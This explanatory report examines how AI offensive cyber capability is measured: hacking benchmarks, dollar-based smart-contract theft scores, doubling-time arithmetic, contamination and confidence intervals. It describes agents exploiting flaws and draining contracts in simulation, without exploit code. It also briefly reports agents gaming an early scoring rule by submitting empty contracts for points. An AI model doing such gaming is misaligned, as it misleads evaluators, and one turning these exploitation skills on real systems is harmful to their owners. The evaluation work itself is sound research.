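# How fast is AI offensive cyber capability growing? Trend estimates and the control of memorisation

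## What is being measured, and in what units?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems, or to make them do things their owners have not allowed. AI companies, universities and government institutes measure this ability in language models by giving them hacking tasks in a simulated environment and recording how much they achieve. If they give the same tasks to models released over a year or two, the slope of the scores plotted against release date is an estimate of how fast the capability is growing.

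Published estimates of growth differ widely. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests the most capable models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, found that the money models could steal in simulation doubled every 1.3 months. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because AISI measured task length in minutes of expert work, while the other group measured stolen money in dollars.

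### Agents, flaws and exploits

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line, towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from AI systems that produce text or images for a person to review, because an agent can change things directly, without going through a person.

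*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes a typical agent for hacking tests. The model receives a description of the task and replies with notes, a plan and one command. A program runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the model's memory, which holds the task description and the last three exchanges. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the 15-round limit.

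A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the program that runs around it. Zhang and colleagues swapped their basic scaffold for one with a fuller terminal and took the best of three attempts with each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% of tasks solved to 20%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. A score therefore measures the model together with its scaffold and its budget of rounds or text, and readers can interpret a trend only if evaluators hold these fixed or at least report them.

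A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone get round its rules, such as a login check that a malformed input can skip. An exploit is a program or sequence of actions that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. A proof of concept is a step between the two. It is an input that proves the flaw is real by triggering it, but gives an attacker nothing useful.

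A working exploit can be much harder to produce than a proof of concept, which only triggers the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. All the models could trigger flaws. With the standard scaffold, only Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, went on to run code of its own choosing, for 21 of the 41 flaws. A test that only checked whether models could trigger flaws would have missed most of that difference.

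Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits. It found no test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Most published growth rates therefore describe exploitation rather than flaw discovery.

### The kinds of test

Evaluators use four main kinds of target. One is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the agent must get past some protection and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Grading is automatic because the string is either right or wrong. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* that a typical challenge runs a single service on a single machine, so it cannot support conclusions about planning a complete attack.

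Some tests give the agent a description of a known flaw in real software and require it to reproduce the flaw. CyberGym, the largest such test discussed here, has 1,507 old flaws. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the flawed program but not a repaired version, a comparison the graders use to check that the agent hit the intended flaw. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are similar to each other, also start from known flaws but require the agent to go further and build a working exploit.

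A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the agent must find and carry out a chain of steps, such as moving from one computer to the next until it reaches protected data. One of AISI's ranges, a corporate network called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. Ranges come closest to a real intrusion, though AISI's two ranges have no active defenders and the agent starts with access to the network.

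In smart-contract theft, the agent must take money from a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed, publicly visible rules. Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, SCONE-bench, consists of 405 real contracts that were robbed between 2020 and 2025, which the agent attacks on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The agent gets the contract's code but no description of the flaw, so it must find the flaw as well as exploit it.

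### One attempt or several

Language models can give different answers each time they attempt a task, so evaluators have to decide how many attempts to count. Pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts. Best@k is the best result over *k* attempts at a task. For tasks scored only as success or failure, Best@k is equivalent to what many papers call pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.

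If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time in one attempt would therefore solve it about 83% of the time in eight. Real gains across many tasks are often much smaller, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in one attempt. If it had a 12.5% chance on every task, three attempts would have raised its score to 33%, but Zhang and colleagues measured 17.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% in one attempt, and two more attempts did not raise its score.

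Which score is more relevant depends on the attack. A thief who can rehearse against a private copy of a blockchain loses little by failing seven times, so Xiao and colleagues used Best@8 for their main results. An intruder on a monitored network may get only one attempt. Epoch AI's list of benchmarks includes results from one, eight, twelve and sixteen attempts. Any of these values of *k* can be used to measure growth, as long as *k* is the same for every model.

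### Four units of growth

The easiest unit to understand is the success rate, the share of tasks that a model solves. It works for any test with a pass mark, but it depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks, and it cannot exceed 100%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a rise from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks. No later model can repeat that fivefold rise, however capable it is, because a 50% success rate can at most double.

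Exploit revenue, the total value in simulated dollars of the funds an agent takes before costs, has no such ceiling until the agent has emptied every contract in the set. Xiao and colleagues prefer it to the success rate because attackers care about money, and because two agents can exploit the same flaw and take very different sums. But revenue depends mainly on how much money a contract held, which has almost nothing to do with how hard the contract was to exploit. Among the thefts that postdate the models' training data, two contracts made up 92% of the value that agents could take, so success or failure on one rich contract can greatly change the total.

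A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. AISI's estimate of 16 minutes at 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means that the model would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble AISI's and the model uses no more than 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Time is a familiar unit, and the horizon can keep growing as long as evaluators can supply longer tasks. However, the measure assumes that human time is a fair guide to how difficult a task is for a machine, which is only roughly true. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Human times are also expensive to collect. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks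 and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

The fourth unit is a composite index, which merges many tests into one number. Epoch AI's version for hacking is the Cyber-ECI. The statistical method behind such indices places the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on a single scale. It can estimate a model's ability even if the model took only some of the tests, so an index can stay in use after any one of its tests is dropped. The scores depend on which tests the makers include, and a point on the scale has no natural meaning, unlike a dollar or a minute. Epoch AI therefore converts a model's distance from the trend into time. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

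### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time *T* is the time in which it doubles. If *T* is in months, the quantity grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*T*).

AISI's November 2025 estimate of an 8-month doubling time implies a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives a factor of about 5.9, and Xiao and colleagues' figure of 1.3 months gives about 600.

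Because the doubling time *T* is in the exponent, a small error in *T* changes the yearly growth factor far more when *T* is short. Shortening *T* from 8 months to 7 raises the factor from 2.8 to 3.3. Shortening it from 1.3 months to 1.1, a difference of about six days, raises the factor from 600 to roughly 1,900. Yearly factors calculated from very short doubling times are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

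Doubling times suit measures in dollars and time horizons. They make little sense for a success rate, which must flatten as it nears 100%, or for the Cyber-ECI, whose trend is a straight line in points. Even where an exponential curve fits well, it summarises past AI models. AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and warns against treating it as a prediction.

### Knowledge cutoffs and contamination

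A model learns most of what it knows from a huge body of text its developer collects before training. The knowledge cutoff is a date chosen so that this training data is said to include little or no material from after it. Contamination means that test tasks or their solutions appear in what a model was trained on or can look up during the test. A contaminated score may reflect recall rather than the skill the evaluator meant to measure, and Peng and colleagues argue that the two are hard to tell apart with current tests.

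Memorisation can distort a trend more than a single score. Newer models usually have later training cutoffs, so they have had the chance to read more about any fixed set of tasks. The inflation in their scores can therefore grow with release date and be mistaken for growing skill. If memorisation inflated every model's score by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change.

The same difference in exposure can appear within a single set of results. Nearly half of the Cybench tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model Zhang and colleagues tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had a cutoff of April 2024 and scored highest. Zhang and colleagues could rule out a large effect from memorisation for the other models but found it difficult to judge for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

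### How Cybench wore out

Cybench also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Zhang and colleagues assembled 40 professional-level CTF challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They measured each challenge's difficulty by the fastest human team's solve time, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Of the eight models they tested in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on a single attempt, solving seven of the 40 challenges (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with 12.5%. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

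Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard* gives an intermediate score of 25%, achieved by the January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which leads nine agents. Anthropic reported a pass@1 of 100% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies it. The company ran 35 of the 40 challenges, omitting five because of infrastructure limits, and the model solved each of the 35 on all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models.

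A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This can happen below 100%, because tests contain faulty tasks. Epoch AI judged about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerability descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. Saturation also flattens a growth curve, because a model slightly better than the test requires gets the same score as one that is vastly better. Many of the tests in early comparisons of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which Epoch AI suspects is partly why some observers saw little difference between the two models.

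Contamination also makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. The competition organisers had published their challenges with detailed write-ups, which could have been in the training data of a model trained in 2025, and a score of 100% does not show whether they were. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 12 smart-contract thefts reported after the training cutoffs of all the models in their comparison, and it exploited the contracts in all 12 cases.

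## How is simulated theft turned into a score?

An evaluator only has to compare two strings to grade a capture-the-flag challenge. To score a theft in dollars, the evaluator needs contracts that a thief could really rob, a copy of the blockchain from before the theft, and a rule for valuing what the agent takes. SCONE-bench, the source of the 1.3-month doubling time, shows how much these choices affect the final number.

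### From a real theft to a test task

Xiao and colleagues drew their 405 contracts from DefiHackLabs, a public repository of scripts that reproduce past smart-contract thefts. Some of those thefts do not suit the test because the thief tricked a person or obtained a private key, the secret code that controls an account. To exclude them, the team had three language models each read the script, search the web and judge whether the theft was within an agent's reach. The team manually reviewed cases where the models disagreed. The models also identified the contract that contained the flaw. The thefts in the final set took place on the Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base blockchains.

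Language models make mistakes in this kind of sorting. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, used a model to label 541 thefts from the same repository, then checked every case by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies. Xiao and colleagues describe manual review only for cases where their models disagreed, so some errors may remain. An error such as a wrong contract address would probably make the task impossible for every model, which would lower all the scores but should have little effect on the growth rate.

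For each task, a program makes a local copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block. A block is a numbered batch of transactions, so its number identifies a moment in the blockchain's history. The copy includes the contracts, balances and prices from that moment. Every model starts from the same state, and nothing it does can affect real money.

Along with the code, the agent receives the contract's token balances and details of the exchanges where its tokens trade. It has a command line, a file editor, standard tools for testing contracts and a program that finds the best route for swapping one token for another. It also starts with 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's native token (ether on Ethereum, BNB on Binance Smart Chain), so it doesn't have to borrow money for an attack, as a real thief might. It can test drafts of its exploit on the local copy for up to 60 minutes.

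### From tokens to dollars

When the session ends, the grader runs the agent's script and checks how much its native-token balance has grown. A gain of at least 0.1 tokens counts as a success. This threshold is meant to exclude tiny arbitrages, which profit from price differences between exchanges and don't require a flaw in the contract. The threshold is low in dollar terms, since 0.1 ether was worth about $260 and 0.1 BNB about $65 at the exchange rates that *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) applied to thefts from late 2024.

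Xiao and colleagues then convert the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. A model's total revenue is

*R* = Σ *gᵢ* × *eᵢ*,

where *gᵢ* is the model's best gain in native tokens from contract *i* over its eight attempts, and *eᵢ* is that day's exchange rate. Exchange rates vary a good deal. By Gervais and Zhou's conversions, 10 BNB was worth about $2,700 in a theft of October 2022 and $6,500 in one of December 2024. This does not favour any model as long as they all attack the same contracts, because the rate for a given contract is the same for all of them. It does give more weight to thefts that happened when cryptocurrency prices were high.

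Xiao and colleagues found that extra attempts add less revenue for recent models than for models from a year earlier, which they attribute to newer models finding the best approach in fewer tries. Scoring each model by the best of its eight attempts (Best@8) therefore helps older models more, and a trend based on single attempts would probably be steeper.

### The $550.1 million total

Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on all 405 contracts. Together the models exploited 207 of them, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. A contract counts as exploited if any model succeeded in any of its eight attempts, which allows up to 80 attempts per contract.

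This total cannot support a growth estimate because it pools the results of all ten models into one number, and a trend needs several. Separating the results by model would not be enough, because most of the thefts happened before the models' knowledge cutoffs and accounts of them may have been in the training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore fit their trend only to thefts after those cutoffs. On these later thefts, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 contracts for at most $4.6 million, less than 1% of the full-set total.

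The total also doesn't show how much profit an attacker could make. Every contract in the set has a flaw that someone has already exploited, but a real attacker has to pay to examine many sound contracts for each flawed one. Xiao and colleagues say they cannot determine the profit for this reason, and they ran a separate scan of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws to come closer to measuring it.

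They describe the $4.6 million as a concrete lower bound on the economic harm such agents could cause. That holds only if, as they say, somebody had pointed the agents at these contracts during 2025. The thief would also have had to rob the contracts before the real attacker did.

### The case for dollars

Xiao and colleagues argue that a score in dollars matches what attackers want and means more to policymakers and the public than a success rate on an unfamiliar test. For most software, pricing a flaw requires guesses about who uses the program and what a repair would cost. A smart contract holds money directly, so the evaluator can count what the agent takes.

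In their example, GPT-5 took $1.12 million from a contract called FPC, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw. Opus 4.5 took three times as much because it searched more systematically for other funds exposed to the flaw. Each run counts as one success, so a pass/fail score does not measure this difference in ability.

Measured growth depends heavily on the choice of unit. Over about a year, the share of post-cutoff contracts that the models could exploit rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, while the revenue from those exploits rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The average success was therefore worth about 33 times as much by the end of the year. Better use of each flaw explains some of that increase, and the rest could come from which additional contracts the newer models happened to exploit.

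### A few rich contracts

The second explanation is hard to dismiss because two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 average about $22,000. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from thefts after its own cutoff, about 95% of it from FPC. If it had taken only as much from FPC as GPT-5 did, with the same results on every other contract, its total would have been about $1.3 million. At a doubling time of 1.3 months, the threefold gap between the two models on FPC equals about two months of growth.

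Large thefts dominate the wider record as well. Huang and colleagues calculated the thief's profit for 539 of their cases and found a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million. The largest theft was $513 million, nearly half of the $1.1 billion total. Any test that adds up dollars from this repository will therefore depend heavily on a few contracts. A larger sample does not fully solve the problem, because it may include an even bigger theft.

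This would matter less if richer contracts were harder to rob, because revenue would then be a rough guide to skill. Xiao and colleagues checked this on 48 contracts robbed since the start of 2025. They compared the size of each theft with several measures of code complexity, including length, number of functions and how deeply the instructions were nested. The correlations lay between −0.02 and −0.10, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. They also compared theft size with how long each contract had been in use, on the theory that harder flaws take longer to find. That correlation was 0.195, or −0.042 with both quantities on logarithmic scales. One contract lost $9.6 million within about two and a half hours of its launch.

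With only 48 contracts, even a measured correlation of zero has a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 either way, so a modest relationship could exist. Complexity and age are also only proxies for how hard a flaw is to exploit. Still, these figures provide no evidence that an agent needs more skill to take $3 million than to take $30,000. Xiao and colleagues call total revenue an imperfect metric because a few outliers dominate it.

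The 2026 update to SCONE-bench has the same weakness, because Cheng and colleagues converted the takings from their 12 newer thefts to dollars in the same way. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Much of the gap came from one contract, Makina, which only Mythos Preview exploited in eight attempts. If the score had been based on success rate, Makina would have counted for one twelfth of it.

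### Scoring the share taken

Huang and colleagues divide the agent's profit by the real thief's profit, cap the result at 1, and average it over 200 thefts. An agent that takes half of what the thief took scores 0.5, whether the thief got $1,000 or $100 million. This gives every contract equal weight while still rewarding an agent for taking more of the money. The agent has 30 minutes and, unlike in SCONE-bench, learns in advance what type of flaw the contract has and which function contains it, so the score measures how well it can exploit a flaw but not whether it can find one.

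They also report the total dollars each model took, so readers can compare the two scores on the same attacks. These are six of the ten models they tested:

| Model | Average share of the thief's profit | Total taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | $24.2 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million |
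| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | $35.0 million |

GLM-5.1 took more money than GPT-5.4 despite a much lower average share. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.5, matters more for a growth estimate. Capability more than doubled between those two models when measured in dollars, but hardly changed when measured by average share. The dollar total better shows how much money was at risk in these 200 cases, but the average share is more reliable for estimating a trend in skill because it depends less on a few large thefts.

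The score cannot exceed 100%, so it will eventually saturate like a success rate, and an agent gets no credit for taking more than the original thief did. An early version of the scoring rule gave 0.3 points for any exploit code that compiled, and agents collected the points by submitting empty contracts. Huang and colleagues now give no credit unless the agent makes a profit.

### Other smart-contract tests

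Gervais and Zhou tested an agent called A1 on 36 thefts from 2021 to 2025, using frozen copies of Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain. They took 27 from VERITE, an existing benchmark for programs that search for exploits automatically. Six language models each ran twice on every case, with up to five rounds of testing and feedback per run. At least one run succeeded on 17 of the 27 VERITE cases (63%) and on 26 of the 36 overall.

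A1 succeeds if it ends with more of the native token than it started with, with no minimum gain like SCONE-bench's 0.1. Five of the 26 successes brought in almost nothing and would have failed under SCONE-bench's rule. In another case, A1 took about $10,300 from a contract that had lost $8.6 million to the real thief. Gervais and Zhou designed A1 to find exploits, not to maximise revenue, so its success rate is a fairer measure of its ability than its dollar total. One contract also supplied $8.59 million of the $9.33 million total, again 92%.

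OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that the company built with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm. Most of the 117 code flaws in the test come from competitions in which auditors look for flaws to win prize money, so thieves may never have used them. EVMbench scores agents separately on finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. In the exploit tasks, the agent tries to drain contracts on a clean local blockchain, which lacks the other contracts and balances of a real one. According to Peng, Wu and Zhou's *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), each flaw in these tasks is worth one point, with partial credit for the fraction of the funds drained, so a single rich contract cannot dominate the score.

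OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The size of that rise is uncertain. The published score for GPT-5.3-Codex on the benchmark's original version was 72.2%, but Peng, Wu and Zhou measured between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they asked the model to do. They ran most configurations only once, and the exploit tasks contain just 24 flaws, so some of the difference could be chance.

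Flaws taken from audits also may not be real, because the auditor may have been wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, examined part of EVMbench and concluded that four of the flaws listed as high-severity do not work as described. The company has a commercial interest in showing the limits of AI auditing, but it gives technical reasons that other specialists can check. If an exploit task contained such a flaw, no agent could earn the point for it. SCONE-bench avoids this problem because its flaws were exploited in real thefts.

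Scores from different tests aren't comparable just because the tests are all based on real thefts. Peng, Wu and Zhou assembled 22 thefts that took place after the release of every model they tested. They gave each of five agents six hours per theft, working on a copy of the blockchain from one block before the attack. None of the 110 combinations of agent and theft produced a profit. One of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, yet its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had exploited 13 of 20 post-cutoff contracts in SCONE-bench. The newer model is unlikely to be weaker. The different thefts may account for part of the gap, but the agents also received different amounts of help. SCONE-bench supplies the contract's code and balances, a large starting fund and eight attempts, while Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents had to retrieve the state of the blockchain and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves.

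## How is a doubling time computed from a few models?

To estimate growth in stolen money, Xiao and colleagues plotted each model's total exploit revenue against its release date, with revenue on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time is how long a straight line through these points takes to rise by a factor of two, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so readers can check how much the answer depends on a single model or contract.

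### Fitting the line

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. A rise from $10,000 to $20,000 covers the same height as a rise from $1 million to $2 million, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. With logarithms to base 2, one unit of height is one doubling.

If a model released *t* months after the first one takes *R* dollars, the line is

log₂ *R* = *a* + *bt*,

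where *a* is the starting level and *b* is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is *T* = 1/*b*. The usual way to choose the line is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope is then

*b* = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²,

where *yᵢ* is the base-2 logarithm of model *i*'s revenue, and *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the dates and the logarithms.

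Suppose three hypothetical models, released in months 0, 4 and 8, steal $10,000, $40,000 and $160,000. Their release dates differ from the average date by −4, 0 and 4 months. Each model steals four times as much as the one before, which is two doublings, so their base-2 logarithms differ from the average logarithm by −2, 0 and 2. The slope is the sum of the products of these differences, 8 + 0 + 8 = 16, divided by the sum of the squared date differences, 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. This gives half a doubling per month, or a doubling time of 2 months.

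This kind of fit measures errors as ratios, so a weak model that stole $5,000 can move the line as much as a strong one that stole $5 million. Models at the two ends of the period affect the slope most, because the formula multiplies each model's logarithm by the distance between its date and the average date. In the invented example, the middle model has no effect on the slope. Zero has no logarithm, so the evaluator must either leave out a model that steals nothing or give it an arbitrary small value.

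### Checking the 1.3 months

Revenue on the post-cutoff contracts rose 920-fold in a year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Since log₂ 920 is about 9.8, revenue doubled about 9.8 times in 12 months, or once every 1.2 months. This is close to the published doubling time of 1.3 months. A small difference is normal because this calculation ignores every model between the first and the last.

The $4.6 million also combines the best takings of three models. Opus 4.5 alone took $3.7 million, which is 740 times the starting value and gives a doubling time of 1.26 months. Its total comes from only 20 contracts, because the team counted thefts after June 2025 for Opus 4.5 and after March 2025 for the other models. The technology site Gizmodo reported an earlier version of the results that used the March cutoff for Opus 4.5. The model took about $4.5 million in that version, and the doubling time was also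 1.3 months. The difference between $3.7 million and $4.5 million is only 0.3 of a doubling in a rise of more than nine, so it barely changes the doubling time.

The $5,000 at the other end affects the estimate just as much, and it comes from about one contract, since the success rate was 2% on a set of 34. The endpoint doubling time is 1.2 months, but it would be 1.4 months if the first model had taken $10,000 and 1.1 months if it had taken $2,500.

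### What happens without FPC

Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million total from FPC. Excluding FPC leaves about $0.2 million, which is 40 times the starting value, and raises the endpoint doubling time to about 2.3 months. Because both dollar figures are rounded, the remainder could be from $0.1 million to $0.3 million, which puts the doubling time between 2.0 and 2.8 months.

The table applies the same endpoint arithmetic to several versions of the result. Xiao and colleagues published the revenues and success rates used in the table, but not these doubling times.

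| Measure at the end of the year | Growth over the year | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models pooled, $4.6 million | 920-fold | 9.8 | 1.2 months |
| Opus 4.5 alone, $3.7 million | 740-fold | 9.5 | 1.3 months |
| Opus 4.5 with GPT-5's takings from FPC, $1.3 million | 260-fold | 8.0 | 1.5 months |
| Opus 4.5 without FPC, $0.2 million | 40-fold | 5.3 | 2.3 months |
| Share of contracts exploited, 55.9% (from 2%) | 28-fold | 4.8 | 2.5 months |

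The row without FPC measures how much the estimate depends on that one contract. It is not a better estimate than the published one, because leaving out a model's best result always makes the model look weaker. Opus 4.5 exploited 12 other contracts, but leaving out all 12 and keeping FPC would hardly change the doubling time. The dollar trend therefore mostly reflects whether each model exploited FPC and how much it took.

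The last row gives every contract equal weight, and its result is close to that of the row without FPC. The growing number of exploited contracts accounts for 4.8 of the 9.8 doublings in revenue, and higher revenue per contract accounts for the other 5.0.

A success rate must flatten as it nears 100%, so another option is to use the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which have no upper limit. The odds rose from about 0.02 to about 1.27 over the year, a doubling time of 2.0 months. All these versions show fast growth, but a doubling time of 2.5 months means roughly 28-fold growth over a year, 2.0 months means roughly 64-fold, and 1.3 months means roughly 600-fold.

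### The May 2026 update

The May 2026 update to SCONE-bench used 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million from these, and Opus 4.7 took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues give a doubling time for Anthropic's models of 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months since then, a rise from 0.9 to 1.4 doublings per month.

Only the slope within one set of contracts measures growth. The $35 million total is not comparable with the $4.6 million from 2025 because the two come from different contracts, and the newer ones held far more money. The models took an average of about $135,000 per contract in the 2025 set, counting failures as zero, while Mythos Preview took an average of $2.9 million in the 2026 set.

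Cheng and colleagues attribute the 1.1-month figure to the original study, but that study gives 1.3 months, and they do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that their figure covers only models before Opus 4.5, whereas the original fit included it. Leaving Opus 4.5 out would make the line steeper if its total lay below the line, which is plausible because it had fewer contracts to exploit. They may also have refitted the earlier models on the 12 new contracts, or used only Anthropic's models. The two figures are best read as versions of one estimate. Doubling or halving the $5,000 starting value changes the result by about as much as the difference between them.

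Neither study's main text gives the number of models in a fit, but we can set limits. The original study tested ten models on the post-cutoff contracts, so its fit uses at most ten points, and fewer if any model stole nothing. The update plots Anthropic models released over the previous year. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six months before the update, so the 0.7-month estimate can use only a handful of models.

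### Did growth speed up?

One contract may account for most of the apparent large acceleration, from a doubling time of 1.1 months to 0.7. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited Truebit. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) reports that real thieves took 8,535 ether, worth $26.44 million, from the platform in early 2026. If Mythos Preview took about as much, Truebit supplied three quarters of its $35 million.

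Without Truebit, the doubling time would rise from 0.7 months to about 1.0 months, which is almost the earlier rate. About 4.4 months passed between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, enough for revenue to double 6.3 times at a doubling time of 0.7 months. Removing Truebit would cut Mythos Preview's total from $35 million to about $8.6 million, a loss of two doublings, which leaves 4.3 doublings in 4.4 months.

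This estimate is rough because it treats the trend as a line from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and because Mythos Preview may have taken less from Truebit than the thieves did. Opus 4.7 certainly took less, since its total from all 12 contracts was about $20 million. If Mythos Preview took $20 million from Truebit, the doubling time without that contract would be about 0.9 months.

Makina is the contract that only Mythos Preview exploited. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* puts the real loss at about $4.13 million, so unless Mythos Preview took much more than the real thief, Makina accounts for less than a third of the $15 million gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Most of the rest probably came from Mythos Preview draining Truebit more completely.

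ExploitGym provides better evidence of a jump in skill because it counts completed tasks instead of dollars, so a single rich target can't account for a large rise. It tests whether models can build working exploits for 898 patched flaws in widely used software. With a limit of two hours per task, Opus 4.6 succeeded with the intended flaw on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157, a roughly tenfold rise between models that Anthropic released only about two months apart.

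A jump by one model is different from a faster trend. Epoch AI, whose index uses the share of SCONE-bench contracts exploited instead of the dollars, placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of a single straight line. Cheng and colleagues fitted a second, steeper line from Opus 4.5 onwards. The steeper line would be the better description if later models kept pulling away from the old one, but Mythos Preview would look like an exception if they fell back towards it. Results from a handful of models can't settle which is right, because two lines have four adjustable numbers and can follow almost any short series of points.

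### What the 90% interval covers

Both studies show a 90% confidence interval as a shaded band around the trend. They compute it by bootstrapping "model-revenue pairs", each consisting of a model's release date and its total revenue. A program draws pairs at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as in the original data. Some models therefore appear two or three times and others not at all. The program fits a line to this new set, then repeats the process many times. The middle 90% of the fitted lines form the band.

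The band therefore shows how much the trend depends on which models happened to be in the study. If one unusual model accounted for most of the slope, the redraws without it would give very different lines and the band would be wide. This check is useful, but weak when there are few models. Four models can produce only 35 different combinations, and four of those repeat a single model, so no line can be fitted to them.

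The method also keeps each model's revenue fixed. Every redraw uses $3.7 million for Opus 4.5, as though any other sample of contracts would have given the same total. To see what this leaves out, suppose the three invented models from earlier attacked the same five contracts. Four of the contracts are small, and the models take $2,500, $5,000 and $10,000 respectively from each. The fifth is large. The first model gets nothing from it, the second takes $20,000 and the third takes $120,000. The totals are again $10,000, $40,000 and $160,000.

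These three points lie exactly on a line. Any redraw that contains at least two different models gives the same doubling time of 2 months, so the bootstrap over models produces an interval with no width at all. Redrawing the five contracts gives a very different picture, because the rich contract may appear several times or not at all:

| Times the rich contract appears | Share of redraws | Doubling time |
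|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4.0 months |
| 1 | 41% | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 20% | 1.5 months |
| 3 or 4 | 6% | 1.3 months or less |

A bootstrap that resamples models and contracts together gives a 90% interval of about 1.4 to 4.0 months. The example is deliberately extreme, since real results never lie exactly on a line, but it shows why a narrow band can be misleading. The second and third models both have high totals because of the same rich contract, so their points are not independent evidence of the trend, even though they fit the same line.

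The same reasoning applies to FPC. A redraw of the 34 contracts has a (33/34)³⁴, or about 36%, chance of leaving it out. Without FPC, endpoint arithmetic gives a doubling time of about 2.3 months. A 90% interval excludes only the highest 5% of results, so its upper end would probably be at least 2.3 months. AISI does redraw tasks as well as runs when it estimates growth in task length.

### Luck, release dates and the shape of the curve

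Chance also affects each model's score, and redrawing fixed totals can't capture that. A model with a 5% chance of exploiting a certain contract on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 34% of the time. Its total could therefore include the contract's full value in one run of the benchmark and nothing from it in another, a difference of $26 million for a contract like Truebit. Cheng and colleagues found that no other model could exploit Makina in eight attempts, but some of those models may still have a small chance of doing so. Repeating the whole set of eight attempts several times would show how much each total varies by chance.

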